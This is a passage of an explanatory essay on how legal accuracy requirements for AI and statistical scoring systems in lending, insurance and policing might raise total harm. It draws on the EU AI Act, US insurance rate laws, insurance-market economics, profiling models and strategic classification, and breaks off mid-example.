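# When regulatory demands for more accurate AI increase aggregate harm

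## What accuracy rules require, and how accurate systems can still do harm

Accuracy rules are legal duties on the makers or users of systems that judge people, such as software that scores loan applicants, sets insurance premiums or picks wanted people out of a crowd. Accuracy means how often, or how closely, a system's outputs match the facts it should predict or recognise. Lawmakers often ask for two other qualities as well. Robustness is how well a system keeps its accuracy when inputs are faulty, conditions change or people try to mislead it. Verifiability is how far outsiders can check a system's performance and decisions through tests, logs, documents or explanations. The rules exist because fewer errors ought to mean less harm. A wrong score can lead a lender to refuse someone a home loan, and a wrong face match can lead police to lock up an innocent person.

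One objection accepts all of this and still expects some accuracy rules to leave society with more harm than before. It runs as a chain of four links:

1. A rule demands accuracy.
2. Systems improve.
3. Organisations use the better systems more widely, or sort people more finely with them.
4. Total harm rises.

The objection depends on all four links, any of which can fail. A company may satisfy a rule with paperwork, without changing its system. A strict rule may reduce use by driving a poor system off the market. Finer sorting may help the people whom cruder sorting treated worst. Legal texts are useful mostly for testing the first link, and records of deployed systems for testing the middle two. Testing the last requires economic models and data about prices, loans and arrests.

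### The European rule

The most prominent accuracy rule is in the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that grades AI systems by risk. It applies to high-risk systems, which can seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Under *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, a high-risk system must "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout its life. Its instructions for use must declare its accuracy levels. It must also cope with errors and faults and resist tampering. If it keeps learning after release, its developers must limit the risk that its biased outputs shape its later inputs.

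The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no number. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) found no adopted standard, guideline or court ruling that fixes a level. It interprets accuracy under the Act as fitness for the system's intended purpose, which is broader than the share of correct answers. A company whose existing system already suits its purpose may therefore have nothing to improve. Accuracy is also only one of many duties under the Act. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) split the rules for high-risk systems into 87 requirements and concluded that only a minority directly address risks specific to AI. Most concern internal processes and documents, which can expose a bad system but don't necessarily lead to a better one.

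Article 15 does not limit how often anyone may use an accurate system, or how finely the system may divide people into groups. Those limits have to come from elsewhere, such as the Act's list of prohibited practices or national law on policing.

The Act's list of high-risk uses, which appears in full in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, covers systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness or establish a credit score, and systems that assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. It also covers several police tools, including some that assess a person's risk of offending, and remote biometric identification. That last category includes live facial recognition, in which cameras compare every passing face with a watchlist of wanted people.

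The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) define these categories more narrowly than their names suggest. They exclude car and home insurance. They also exclude software that only sets the price of a loan, even if it uses a credit score, unless a single integrated system both assesses the borrower and sets the rate. A lender could therefore use a tool not covered by Article 15 to divide its borrowers into ever finer price bands. The guidelines also clarify that the credit category does not give anyone a right to credit.

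The European Commission explains that life and health insurance belong on the list because systems "not properly designed, developed, and used" can lead to financial exclusion and discrimination. This explanation attributes the danger to bad or badly handled systems, but exclusion can also happen without any mistake. A life insurer that correctly predicts an early death has a commercial reason to refuse the applicant or charge him more, and a better prediction strengthens that reason.

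These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses on the list, according to the National Law Review. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. Its preamble cites delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for checking compliance. Even after those dates, the duties will not apply to a system already on the market unless its design changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities, including the police, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

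Nobody can therefore compare lending or policing before and after the Act's accuracy duty, so the evidence has to come from older rules, and much of it concerns statistical risk scores that are not AI. Some of the best evidence comes from natural experiments, in which a change in law or practice lets researchers compare affected with unaffected people, or the periods before and after the change. These studies can show how better or worse prediction affected a particular market, but it takes a further inference to conclude that AI would have the same effects on a larger scale.

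### Older American rules

The United States has had an accuracy duty for credit files since the 1970s. Under the U.S. Code's *Compliance procedures*, a consumer reporting agency (a company that collects records of people's debts and payments and sells reports on them) must follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy" of the information about the individual. This phrase is stronger than Europe's "appropriate level", but it applies only to the information in the file, so it can improve a lender's predictions only by improving the data behind them. An agency may have broken the law if a report shows a missed payment that never happened, but the duty does not help a borrower whom a lender's score misjudges even though every entry is true.

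Insurance law comes closer to regulating the prediction itself. Under the Maine Legislature's *Rate standards*, as in most American states, rates may not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. State regulators draft common rules through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose model laws (NAIC, 2021) treat price differences as unfairly discriminatory when, allowing for "practical limitations", they fail to reflect equitably the differences in expected losses and expenses.

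This is an accuracy standard for prices. An insurer violates it by charging two equally risky drivers different amounts, and charging a safe driver and a dangerous one the same can also count against the insurer. The standard allows for practical limitations, but these shrink as data and models improve, which weakens an insurer's defence for keeping broad classes. On that reading, the law pushes insurers towards finer classes without any new legislation.

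The wording of statutes is often less strict. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Rate standards* allow different premiums for different risks as long as rates reflect the differences "with reasonable accuracy", which permits fine distinctions without plainly requiring them. They also let insurers average rates broadly among people who share a group policy. Few rules in any field set a numerical minimum for accuracy, though Virginia requires a score of at least 98 percent for the facial recognition its police use.

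### Pools, classes and prices

A small example shows how an accurate insurance price can do harm. A risk pool is a group whose members pay into a common fund that covers any member's losses. Suppose 100 neighbours each own a €500 bicycle, and thieves take two of the bicycles a year. If everybody pays €10 a year, the fund can replace both.

Risk classification means sorting people by predicted loss or default so that each class gets its own price or decision. Suppose the neighbours discover that the 50 bicycles parked on the street account for 90 percent of the thefts, and the 50 in locked cellars for the rest. Accurate prices are then €18 for street owners and €2 for cellar owners. The fund still collects €1,000 and, at first, thieves still take two bicycles, so the new prices only shift money between the two groups. Whether the change does good depends on how owners respond. Some street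 owners may find cellar space to save €16 a year, and thefts may fall. Others who have no cellar and cannot afford €18 may go without cover.

Keeping a single price can also do harm through adverse selection, in which low-risk people leave a pool because its price suits high-risk people. If everyone must pay €10, a cellar owner who knows that her expected loss is €2 may well drop out. Once all the cellar owners have gone, the fund needs €18 from each street owner anyway, and half the neighbours have no insurance. NAMIC, an American insurers' trade body, argues that laws restricting how insurers assess applicants cause adverse selection, among other damage. NAMIC has an interest in that conclusion, but adverse selection does occur, and it is the main reason to expect accurate classification to help. Regulators can also use risk adjustment, which pays an insurer more for members with higher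 predicted costs, so that the insurer has less reason to avoid them. That requires accurate prediction too.

Reclassification risk is the danger of moving to a worse price class when new information arrives. A woman of 40 renews her life insurance every year. A routine blood test shows diabetes, and her next premium doubles. The test was accurate, and the new price may have been too, but she had no protection against the bad news. A long contract at a fixed premium would have given her some. Her friends whose tests came back clear faced the same risk until their results arrived, so finer information can be a loss even to the people it ends up favouring.

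Insurers can also use prediction for price discrimination, which means charging people different prices for reasons other than the cost of serving them, usually their willingness to pay. Suppose an insurer charges one cellar owner €2 and his neighbour, who has the same cellar and the same risk, €4 because the neighbour's record shows that he never compares offers. The insurer's model may predict shopping habits very accurately. Pennsylvania's regulators have barred the practice, which the trade calls price optimization. According to *Price optimization*, by the consumer group United Policyholders, the regulators reminded insurers that people with identical risk profiles must pay the same premium. A rule that required only accuracy would not have barred the practice.

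### Counting the harm

Aggregate harm is harm summed over everyone affected, including people about whom the system was right. A short formula separates its parts:

H = N(c + e·m)

N is the number of uses, c is the harm of a correct use, e is the error rate, and m is the extra harm an error adds to c. In live facial recognition, c might be the loss of privacy when cameras scan a passer-by and correctly find no match. The harm m would be that of a false alert, which wrongly matches someone to the watchlist. In lending, c would include the harm to an applicant whom the lender rightly refuses.

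Suppose each error does 1 unit of harm and each correct use does 0.001 units. A system with an error rate of 1 percent handles a million cases. Its makers then cut the error rate to 0.1 percent, and use grows to ten million cases.

| With c = 0.001 and m = 1 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Uses (N) | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Error rate (e) | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Harm from errors (N·e·m) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
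| Harm that occurs without any error (N·c) | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Total harm (H) | 11,000 | 20,000 |

Total harm nearly doubles while the number of errors stays at 10,000, so the whole increase comes from uses in which the system worked.

How much use must grow before total harm rises depends on c. In the example, harm per use falls from 0.011 to 0.002, so total harm rises only if use grows more than 5.5-fold. If correct uses did no harm, use would have to grow more than tenfold. Even a flawless system would do more harm than the original once it passed 11 million uses, since accuracy cannot bring total harm below N·c.

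Finer sorting can raise total harm even when use doesn't grow, because it can raise c, the harm of a correct use. With the number of cases still at one million and the error rate again cut to 0.001, total harm exceeds its old level of 11,000 if c rises from 0.001 to more than 0.010. This might happen if more precise pricing pushes high-risk people out of insurance. Whether real markets produce anything like this tenfold increase is an empirical question.

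The formula leaves out benefits, which any verdict on a rule has to include. If each use brings a benefit b, the net result is N(b − c − e·m). With b at 0.005, the original system produces a net loss of 6,000 and the improved one a net gain of 30,000, even though harm has nearly doubled. Errors do the same total damage in both cases, so the change makes things worse overall only if b is smaller than c, meaning that a correct use does more harm than good. Some correct uses plausibly do, but others are close to harmless or even helpful, as when a lender refuses a loan that would have ruined the applicant. The benefit and the harm also often go to different people. For example, an insurer may keep the profit from more precise pricing while its customers bear the cost.

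"Aggregate" can be read in more than one way. In the example, total harm rises from 11,000 to 20,000, while average harm per use falls by four-fifths. For someone concerned with the worst-off, little has changed, because 10,000 cases still end in an error that does as much damage as before. For the bicycle owners, classification leaves total and average payments unchanged but raises the bill of the worst-off from €10 to €18.

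An overall error rate also doesn't show who is worst off. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, describe how developers can build many models with similar overall accuracy that decide the same person's case differently. They argue that the Act requires providers to report performance for specific persons as well as for whole datasets. If a bank replaces its credit model with an equally accurate one, the new model can refuse an applicant the old one approved and approve another it refused, while N and e stay the same.

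## Economic models of insurance and pricing: when better information leaves people worse off

Insurance works only while nobody knows who will suffer the loss. Once everyone knows which house will burn, no insurer will cover it for less than the damage, and the owners of the other houses have no reason to buy insurance. An accurate prediction can therefore leave people without protection they wanted.

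Hirshleifer (1971) gave this argument its classic form in *The Private and Social Value of Information*. In his model, people own claims to corn, each of which pays out in only one possible future. There are no insurers, so people insure themselves by trading these claims in a perfect market. A farmer whose land yields well only in wet years can sell part of her wet-year harvest in return for corn in dry years. If somebody announces before the market opens that the year will be dry, her wet-year claims are worthless and she has nothing to trade. Nobody can tell beforehand whom the announcement will ruin. Hirshleifer concluded that a community of risk-averse people, who prefer a sure sum to a gamble with the same average, would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until they had traded, after which the same news would do no damage.

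The result changes if people can act on the information. A forecast that arrives before planting lets farmers choose the right crop, and Hirshleifer accepted that this gain could offset the added risk. In insurance, it similarly matters whether a prediction helps anyone prevent a loss, as when a cyclist moves her bicycle into a cellar, or only helps the insurer decide whom to charge more.

Hirshleifer also showed that the private reward for prediction can far exceed its value to society. In his numerical example, a person who alone learns the future raises her expected utility (a measure of well-being that accounts for risk) from 9.54 to 10.21, and her whole gain comes from the people she trades with. If everybody learns it at once, and all own the same things, utility stays at 9.54. Similarly, an insurer that spots low-risk customers before its rivals do can profit by luring them away, even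 if its model never prevents an accident.

### A worked example

Suppose everyone has €100 and may lose €75. Half the people have a 0.1 probability of this loss, and the other half 0.3. Utility is the square root of wealth, so each extra euro matters less than the last. Insurers sell full cover, have no running costs and compete until they break even.

If nobody can tell the two groups apart, everyone pays a premium equal to the average expected loss, €15. Each person then has €85 whether or not they suffer a loss, which gives a utility of 9.22.

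If insurers can sort people accurately into the two groups, premiums become €7.50 and €22.50. Low-risk people then have a utility of 9.62 and high-risk people 8.80, for an average of 9.21. With perfect foresight, insurers would know who was going to lose the €75 and would charge those people €75 and everyone else nothing. Four-fifths of the population would have a utility of 10 and one-fifth a utility of 5, so the average would be 9.00, the same as with no insurance.

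In money terms, a utility of 9.22 is worth a guaranteed €85, an average of 9.21 is worth €84.83, and 9.00 is worth €81. Someone who did not yet know her own group would therefore pay up to 17 cents to avoid accurate classes and up to €4 to avoid perfect foresight.

The cost is only 17 cents because the classes move premiums by just €7.50 in either direction. It grows roughly with the square of the spread in premiums. If a better model splits each class in half, it might find probabilities of 0 and 0.2 within the safer class and 0.2 and 0.4 within the riskier one. Premiums that match these estimates, the best available, then range from zero to €30, and the cost doubles to 33 cents.

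As with the bicycles, the averages hide a much larger transfer, here €7.50 from each high-risk person to each low-risk one.

### When people know their own risk

The ranking reverses if people know which group they belong to and can decline insurance. Suppose insurers still have to charge everyone the same price. A low-risk person who buys at €15 has a utility of 9.22. Without insurance, she has a 90 percent chance of keeping €100 and a 10 percent chance of ending with €25, which gives a utility of 9.50, so she leaves. Once the low-risk group has left, the premium has to rise to €22.50. High-risk people still buy because their utility is 8.80 with insurance at that price and 8.50 without it. Average utility is now 9.15, equivalent to having €83.75 for certain.

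Accurate risk classes give a higher average utility here, 9.21, and leave nobody worse off. High-risk people pay €22.50 either way. Low-risk people get cover at a price they are willing to pay, which raises their utility from 9.50 to 9.62.

The pool survives only if low-risk people choose to stay. A low-risk person will pay up to €9.75 for full cover, because having €90.25 for certain gives her the same utility, 9.50, as going uninsured. The pooled premium is €7.50 plus €15 times the high-risk share, so low-risk people stay only if that share is 15 percent or less. At 10 percent, everyone pays €9 and chooses to stay, and accurate risk classes again lower average utility, though only slightly.

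In this example, better classification therefore lowers average welfare if the pool would have survived without it, and raises average welfare if the pool would have collapsed. A pool can survive because the law makes cover compulsory, because few people are high-risk, or because customers know no more about their own risk than the insurer does.

*Economic Effects of Risk Classification Bans* (Dionne and Rothschild, 2014), a survey of this literature, also distinguishes compulsory from voluntary insurance. If everyone must buy a standard policy with full cover, banning risk classification only changes who pays. If purchase is voluntary and high-risk people are numerous, the ban can drive low-risk people out of the market and leave high-risk people paying the same price they would have paid without it.

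How bad a collapsed pool looks depends on what one counts. The survey mentions a criterion called loss coverage, which gives equal weight to equal expected losses. In the example, the collapse leaves half the people uninsured, but the half who remain face three-quarters of the expected losses. The collapse therefore leaves a quarter of expected losses uninsured, which is still worse than the full coverage that accurate classes provide.

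Customers may also choose how much to learn. Dionne and Rothschild consider people who don't know their risk and can take a private test whose result they may show to an insurer. People with good results show them and get a low price, while those with bad results hide them, so the insurer can't tell them from the untested. As more people test, bad risks make up a larger share of the untested group, its terms worsen, and the pressure to test grows. Either nobody or everybody may end up tested. Where both outcomes are possible, everyone is better off if nobody tests, judged before they learn their results. Medical tests complicate this because a result may also guide treatment, so a person who avoids a test to protect her premium may also harm her health.

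### The case for classification

The example so far allows only full cover, but real insurers can also vary the amount. *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) models this case. It assumes that customers know their accident probabilities but companies do not, that customers are otherwise identical, that each buys a single policy, and that new insurers can enter freely.

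Under these assumptions, no insurer can keep selling everyone the same policy. A rival can always attract just the low-risk customers by offering slightly less cover at a lower rate, which leaves the original insurer with customers who cost more than they pay. If the market settles, high-risk people buy full cover at a rate that reflects their risk, and low-risk people buy a cheaper policy with too little cover to attract high-risk people.

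In the worked example, the cheap policy costs €1.47 and pays out only about €14.70 after a €75 loss. Any more cover at that rate would attract the high-risk group. The table shows this outcome alongside the others.

| Arrangement | Low-risk utility | High-risk utility | Average | Equivalent sure wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One compulsory pool | 9.22 | 9.22 | 9.22 | €85.00 |
| Accurate classes, full cover | 9.62 | 8.80 | 9.21 | €84.83 |
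| Insurers can't sort, partial cover on sale | 9.55 | 8.80 | 9.18 | €84.23 |
| Insurers can't sort, only full cover on sale | 9.50 | 8.80 | 9.15 | €83.75 |
| Perfect foresight, or no insurance | 9.50 | 8.50 | 9.00 | €81.00 |

When insurers cannot tell who is high-risk, low-risk people are worse off and high-risk people are no better off. Rothschild and Stiglitz concluded that if high-risk people disclosed their risk, some people would gain and nobody would lose. This is the clearest theoretical argument for accurate classification. Its weakness is that the market may not reach a stable outcome. When few people are high-risk, an insurer can draw customers away from the separate policies for each group by offering one policy to everyone, and a rival can then break up that pool by attracting its low-risk members.

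Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko later changed the model so that firms and customers choose what information to disclose. They found that a stable outcome always exists, in which everyone buys a pooled policy and high-risk people top it up to full cover at their own rate. This outcome is efficient, in that no change could help one person without hurting another. If the pooled policy subsidizes high-risk people, accurate sorting would end that subsidy.

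Insurers rarely know a person's exact risk, but they see categories, such as age or sex, that are only loosely related to it. Crocker and Snow studied this situation in 1986. Dionne and Rothschild explain the 1986 result with two risk types and two categories, one of which contains more high-risk people. Customers know their own risk type, and insurers can see each customer's category at no cost.

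The effect of allowing insurers to use the category depends on whether low-risk people were already subsidising high-risk people. In these models, low-risk people sometimes pay the subsidy willingly, because it makes high-risk people less eager to buy the cheap policy and so lets insurers add more cover to it. If there is no subsidy with or without categories, allowing them changes nothing. If a subsidy becomes worthwhile within the safer category only once categories are allowed, people in that category gain and nobody else loses. If low-risk people were already subsidising high-risk people across the whole market, allowing categories can leave everyone in the riskier category worse off.

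Crocker and Snow's claim covers this last case too. They showed that a government could lift the ban, tax some policies and subsidise others, and leave everyone at least as well off as before. A ban is therefore inefficient even when lifting it alone would hurt people. Casey Rothschild's *The Efficiency of Categorical Discrimination in Insurance Markets* (2011) extended the conclusion to categories that insurers must pay to observe. His remedy is a basic compulsory public insurance policy that locks in the existing subsidy before insurers start sorting customers.

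The efficiency argument is that the winners from better sorting could compensate the losers, but they may not do so. Hoy (1982), in *Categorizing Risks in the Insurance Industry*, compared markets before and after imperfect sorting, without any compensating tax, and found that everyone gained only where the high-risk group had not been subsidized beforehand. Dionne and Rothschild accept the efficiency argument but concede that in many settings, perhaps most, there is no apparent practical way to compensate the losers. If a legislature relaxes its pricing rules and never passes the tax, the high-risk group pays more.

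Riskier groups sometimes get no offer of insurance instead of a worse price. Dionne and Rothschild describe work by the economist Nathaniel Hendren on markets with many levels of risk, where a market can disappear because nobody is willing to pay the average cost of covering everyone riskier than themselves. If the pooled population can support a market but its riskier category can't support one alone, allowing insurers to classify people by risk leaves that category without private insurance.

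These models also assume that applicants already know their risk. A newer review, *The Theory of Risk Classification* (Crocker, Rothschild and Snow, 2025), concludes that the efficiency of sorting depends on who knows what, and on whether applicants learn about themselves from how an insurer classifies them. The 1976 assumptions fit poorly when a model predicts illness better than the patient can. The patient had no private knowledge to exploit, so there was less adverse selection to correct, and the new premium gives the patient the kind of news that Hirshleifer's traders would have paid to suppress.

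### Premiums that change every year

The models above cover a single period, in which a person's risk is fixed. Over a lifetime people move between risk classes, which creates a trade-off between adverse selection and reclassification risk. Handel, Hendel and Whinston (2015) estimated the size of this trade-off in *Equilibria in Health Exchanges*. They used three years of health claims and plan choices from one large American employer to estimate how sick people expected to be and how much they disliked risk. They then simulated a competitive market in which 10,372 people aged 25 to 65 had to buy either a generous plan that paid about 90 percent of medical costs or a basic plan that paid about 60 percent.

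When insurers had to charge everyone the same price, adverse selection drove the generous plan out of the market. Healthier people chose the basic plan, the generous one became too expensive for those who remained, and everyone ended up with basic cover at $4,051 a year. A person with typical risk aversion would have paid $619 a year to have the generous plan at its average cost instead, which is a measure of the loss from keeping health information out of premiums.

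Handel and colleagues then let insurers sort people into four equal groups by predicted medical spending. About a third of the healthiest group now bought generous cover. But the basic plan cost $289 in the healthiest group and $9,802 in the sickest, and a person could expect to spend time in both over the years. A 25-year-old who didn't yet know how her health would develop would have paid $3,082 a year to return to the single price, even after subtracting the benefit of reduced adverse selection. That is about five times the $619 and about half of average medical spending.

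Finer sorting made matters worse, as these results for a person with constant income show.

| Number of price groups | Share buying the generous plan | Yearly loss compared with one price |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | $1,920 |
| 4 | 10% | $3,082 |
| 10 | 17% | $5,357 |
| 20 | 19% | $8,590 |
| 50 | 37% | $11,578 |
| Every person priced at own risk | 73% | $14,733 |

Each refinement gave insurers better information, and more people bought generous cover, as the case for classification predicts, but the loss still grew. The largest figures are less reliable than the pattern. Handel and colleagues warn that their measure of risk aversion can produce implausibly large losses when the stakes are very large, and the last figure is more than twice average medical spending per person.

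The ranking was reversed in the worked example, where sorting cost 17 cents and the collapsed pool cost €1.25. Much of the difference comes from the assumptions. Premiums in the simulation differ by thousands of dollars. Everyone in it also has to buy a plan, so adverse selection can push people into less generous cover but not out of insurance. If people could drop out, the $619 loss from adverse selection would probably be larger.

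The results also depend on assumptions about income, borrowing and age-based pricing. Health-based prices are low for the young, who earn less, so people whose pay rises steeply and who cannot borrow may prefer them. Managers at the firm were $886 a year better off with four price groups, but this advantage disappeared with 50 groups, and also when insurers could charge by age in every case. In a slightly different version of the model, letting people save and borrow freely reduced the loss caused by four price groups from $3,352 to $1,540, but also reduced the loss caused by adverse selection from $765 to $269. The data describe employees of one firm, who may differ a good deal from people who buy insurance on their own.

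Longer contracts could in principle remove the problem. Dionne and Rothschild point to policies that guarantee renewal at a price that doesn't depend on later changes in the customer's health. Customers pay more at the start, while they are healthy, for that protection. People with little money when young find this expensive, so private markets tend to leave part of the risk uncovered.

### Prices based on what buyers will pay

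The records that help insurers estimate costs can also enable price discrimination. *The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2015) studies a monopolist that uses data to divide buyers into groups and sets a separate price for each group. It measures the benefit to buyers as surplus, the difference between the most a buyer would have paid and the price she paid.

Suppose such a seller has 90 potential customers and no costs. Thirty would pay at most €10, thirty at most €20 and thirty at most €30. With no data to tell them apart, the seller earns the most by charging everyone €20. Sixty people buy, the seller earns €1,200, and the thirty who would have paid €30 each save €10.

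Now suppose the seller has data that divide people into two groups. The first contains everybody in the €10 band and half of each of the other bands. A price of €10 earns as much from this group as any other price, and we can assume the seller picks it. The second group contains the remaining thirty people, and the seller earns the most from them by charging €20. If the data instead show the most each person would pay, the seller charges each person that amount.

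| What the seller knows | People who buy | Seller's profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about individuals | 60 | €1,200 | €300 |
| Which of two mixed groups each person is in | 90 | €1,200 | €600 |
| Each person's exact limit | 90 | €1,800 | €0 |

Bergemann and colleagues proved that only three limits apply to how much buyers and the seller can gain. Buyers can't do worse than zero, because they can refuse to buy. The seller can't earn less than it would by charging everyone a single price, because it can ignore the data. Together they can't gain more than the total gains from trade, which are €1,800 here. For any combination within those limits, some way of dividing the buyers into groups produces it. Buyers in the example can therefore gain anywhere from nothing to €600, which is the total gains minus what the seller could earn without data.

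An accuracy requirement does not determine which of these outcomes occurs, because both sets of data in the table are correct. The cruder data doubles the buyers' surplus. The finer data predicts perfectly and brings everyone into the market, which raises total surplus from €1,500 to €1,800, but the seller takes all of it.

Sellers may also change what they offer. In *Screening and Segmenting*, Heumann, Bergemann and Wang model a monopolist that can vary quality as well as price. They find that, under fairly mild conditions, every way of dividing the market hurts consumers if demand is sufficiently more responsive to price than supply is. Otherwise, some divisions can help consumers.

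Competition limits this kind of pricing, but less so for people who don't shop around. British insurers, for example, used to charge long-standing customers more than new ones.

### Actuarial fairness and solidarity

Moving a euro from one person to another is acceptable by the standard of average utility if total utility rises. Many people on both sides of the insurance debate reject this standard because they think someone has a right to the euro.

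Actuarial fairness is the principle that each person should pay for the risk she brings to the pool. The law professor Kenneth Abraham, in *Efficiency and Fairness in Insurance Risk Classification*, notes how easily people conclude that different predicted losses should mean different prices. In the worked example, a low-risk person in the single pool pays €15 for cover that costs the insurer €7.50. The other half of her premium subsidizes people she never chose to help, who may be richer than she is. A society that wants to help the sick or the unlucky can do it through taxes, which take account of what people can afford and are visible to voters. An actuarial paper, *Classification Standards*, similarly argues that insurers' classes cannot solve every social problem and that nobody should try to make them do so. Prices that follow risk also reward people for reducing it, which the legal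 scholars Avraham, Logue and Schwarcz give as one reason why the law lets insurers discriminate at all.

Solidarity is the principle that members of a pool should share its losses whatever their individual risk. Much risk is unchosen, as with an inherited disease, and a higher premium can't change the genes a person inherits. Before they knew their own health, most people would have agreed to share, as the 25-year-old in the simulation would have, at a price of $3,082 a year. On this view, a healthy person who demands a lower premium after a good test result is trying to leave an agreement she would have accepted before the test.

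Defenders of solidarity can also question whether there is a single fair premium. The fair price for the same high-risk person is €15 when insurers can't tell people apart, €22.50 when they can recognise his group, and either nothing or €75 when they can foresee whether he will have a loss, even though his body and behaviour don't change. If a fair premium is one that matches the best available prediction, then under perfect prediction each person's premium would equal his own loss, and there would be no insurance.

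An actuary can answer that prediction will never be perfect, and that a principle can be sound in ordinary cases even if it fails at an impossible extreme. She can add that solidarity depends on low-risk people staying in the pool. If they know their risk is low and are free to leave, many will go despite appeals to share, and those who remain will pay the high-risk price anyway.

Solidarity is a weak reason to charge everyone the same price for a risk they control, such as where they park a bicycle. When people can't control a risk and need the cover to live decently, actuarial fairness is a weak reason to charge the sick more. The disagreement is therefore mostly about risks that people partly control, such as those linked to their weight or address. A more accurate model won't settle these cases, because it can predict a loss without showing how much of it the customer could have avoided.

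## Models of behaviour: how people, police and firms respond to better prediction

In the insurance models above, behaviour is mostly fixed, so thieves take two bicycles a year whatever the premiums. In practice, people adjust to how an organisation uses a prediction, and rival organisations adjust to each other. A prediction can therefore be right about individuals and still increase total harm once everyone has adjusted.

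### Police searches

Suppose a town has two groups of 1,000 people, A and B, and its police can make 200 searches a year. They first search 100 people at random in each group, and at that level of policing 10 percent of Group A and 5 percent of Group B offend. The police then learn from an accurate risk model that Group A offends twice as often, and they move all their searches there. Group A's offending rate falls to 9 percent because its members face twice as many searches, while Group B's rises to 7 percent because its members face none.

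| | Searches spread equally | All searches in Group A |
|---|---|---|
| Offences in Group A | 100 | 90 |
| Offences in Group B | 50 | 70 |
| Total offences | 150 | 160 |
| Searches that find an offender | 15 of 200 (7.5%) | 18 of 200 (9%) |
| Innocent people searched in Group A | 90 | 182 |

The hit rate (the share of searches that find an offender) is the usual measure of success, and it rises from 7.5 to 9 percent. But there are also ten more offences, and police search about twice as many innocent members of Group A. The prediction remains true because Group A still offends more.

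Crime rises because the 100 searches that the police moved prevent 10 offences in Group A, whereas they used to prevent 20 in Group B. In general, moving a search from one group to another raises total crime if it deters fewer offences in the new group than in the old one. Police can't tell this from offending rates alone, because those rates don't measure how many people would stop offending if the risk of a search went up.

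Persico's *Racial Profiling, Fairness, and Effectiveness of Policing* (2002) models people as deciding whether to offend based on their legal earning opportunities and their chance of being searched. It gives exact conditions under which forcing the police to search two groups equally reduces total crime. These conditions depend on how legal earnings vary within each group, because extra searches deter only people who were close to undecided. A group with very poor legal prospects may offend a lot but contain few such people.

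The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt turned this into a general case against profiling. In *Against Prediction* (2007), he argued that profiling will probably increase crime overall if the profiled group's offending is less elastic to policing, meaning that it changes by a smaller percentage than other people's when policing changes by 1 percent. A lower elasticity alone is not quite enough, because 1 percent of a high offending rate is a larger number of offences. If Group A offends at twice the rate of Group B and the police search both at the same rate, shifting a few searches to Group A raises crime only if its elasticity is less than half of Group B's.

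Group size matters too, as the statistician Cosma Shalizi explains in a review of the book. When police concentrate searches on a small minority, they leave a large majority unsearched, so even a modest rise in the majority's offending rate can outweigh a fall in the minority's offending.

One reply is that the harm in the example comes from the police using the risk model to raise their hit rate, which they don't have to do. A force that aimed to minimise crime, and knew how each group responded, would keep enough searches in Group B and could use the same risk scores without harm.

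Another reply is that nobody knows whether the condition holds. Harcourt concedes that American data on police searches contain no measures of comparative offending or elasticity. Peter Moskos, another reviewer of the book, finds the argument intriguing "more as theory than as practice".

*Understanding the Effects of Anti-Profiling Policies* (2010), a rare attempt to measure these responses, provides evidence against Harcourt's condition. It examined New Jersey after a racial profiling scandal pushed the state's police towards race-neutral enforcement. Annual arrests of minorities for motor vehicle theft fell by an estimated 16 to 33 percent, and vehicle theft rose in areas where minorities lived. The implied elasticities did not suggest that minorities responded to policing differently from the general population. If elasticities are equal, a search deters more offences in the group that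 offends more, so moving some searches to that group reduces crime. The estimate covers one type of crime, mainly in one state, though Maryland showed similar patterns.

Predictions about individuals raise a further problem that doesn't depend on differences between groups. *Privacy, Transparency, and Policing* (Ichihashi 2023) builds on Persico's model but lets the police learn how much each citizen stands to gain from crime. A citizen offends if this gain exceeds the penalty for being caught multiplied by the chance of being searched. Suppose gains range evenly from 0 to 1, the penalty is 2, and the police can search a tenth of the population. If they search at random, the expected penalty for offending is 0.2, so the 80 percent of people with larger gains offend.

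If the police can secretly learn how much each person would gain from crime, everyone offends. The police then know who is offending, so they have no reason to search anyone else. But a citizen who is sure of never being searched has no reason to obey the law. Searches therefore deter nobody, even though every search finds an offender.

The outcome improves if citizens can see what the police know about them. The police then choose to know less. The information that minimises crime correctly labels people with little to gain from crime and gives each person with a lot to gain a random label from that group. In the example, people with gains up to 0.4 get correct labels. Every label then covers the same mixture of 40 percent low-gain and 60 percent high-gain people, so the police have no reason to concentrate on any one label. They can search the people under each label just often enough to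 deter the low-gain ones, and crime falls to 60 percent.

The prediction that everyone offends depends on the assumption that only the risk of a search deters people. In this example, the problem also disappears if the police can search at least a quarter of the population. Within those limits, the model implies that outsiders need to be able to verify what data the police hold, even if the data contain no errors, because secret accuracy weakens deterrence.

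### Gaming and effort

Loan applicants also adjust. If they know roughly how a score works, some will improve their record without becoming more likely to repay, for example by opening extra credit lines. A robust system has to stay accurate despite this, and the simplest way is to require a higher score. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) studies who is harmed by that higher requirement.

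Suppose applicants' chances of repaying a loan are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a lender wants to accept everyone whose chance is at least 0.5. If nobody games the score, 75 percent of the lender's decisions are right. Now suppose applicants can make their chances look better, and that adding 0.25 costs an applicant as much as the loan is worth to her. Everyone whose true chance is at least 0.25 then gets a loan, and the share of right decisions falls to 69 percent.

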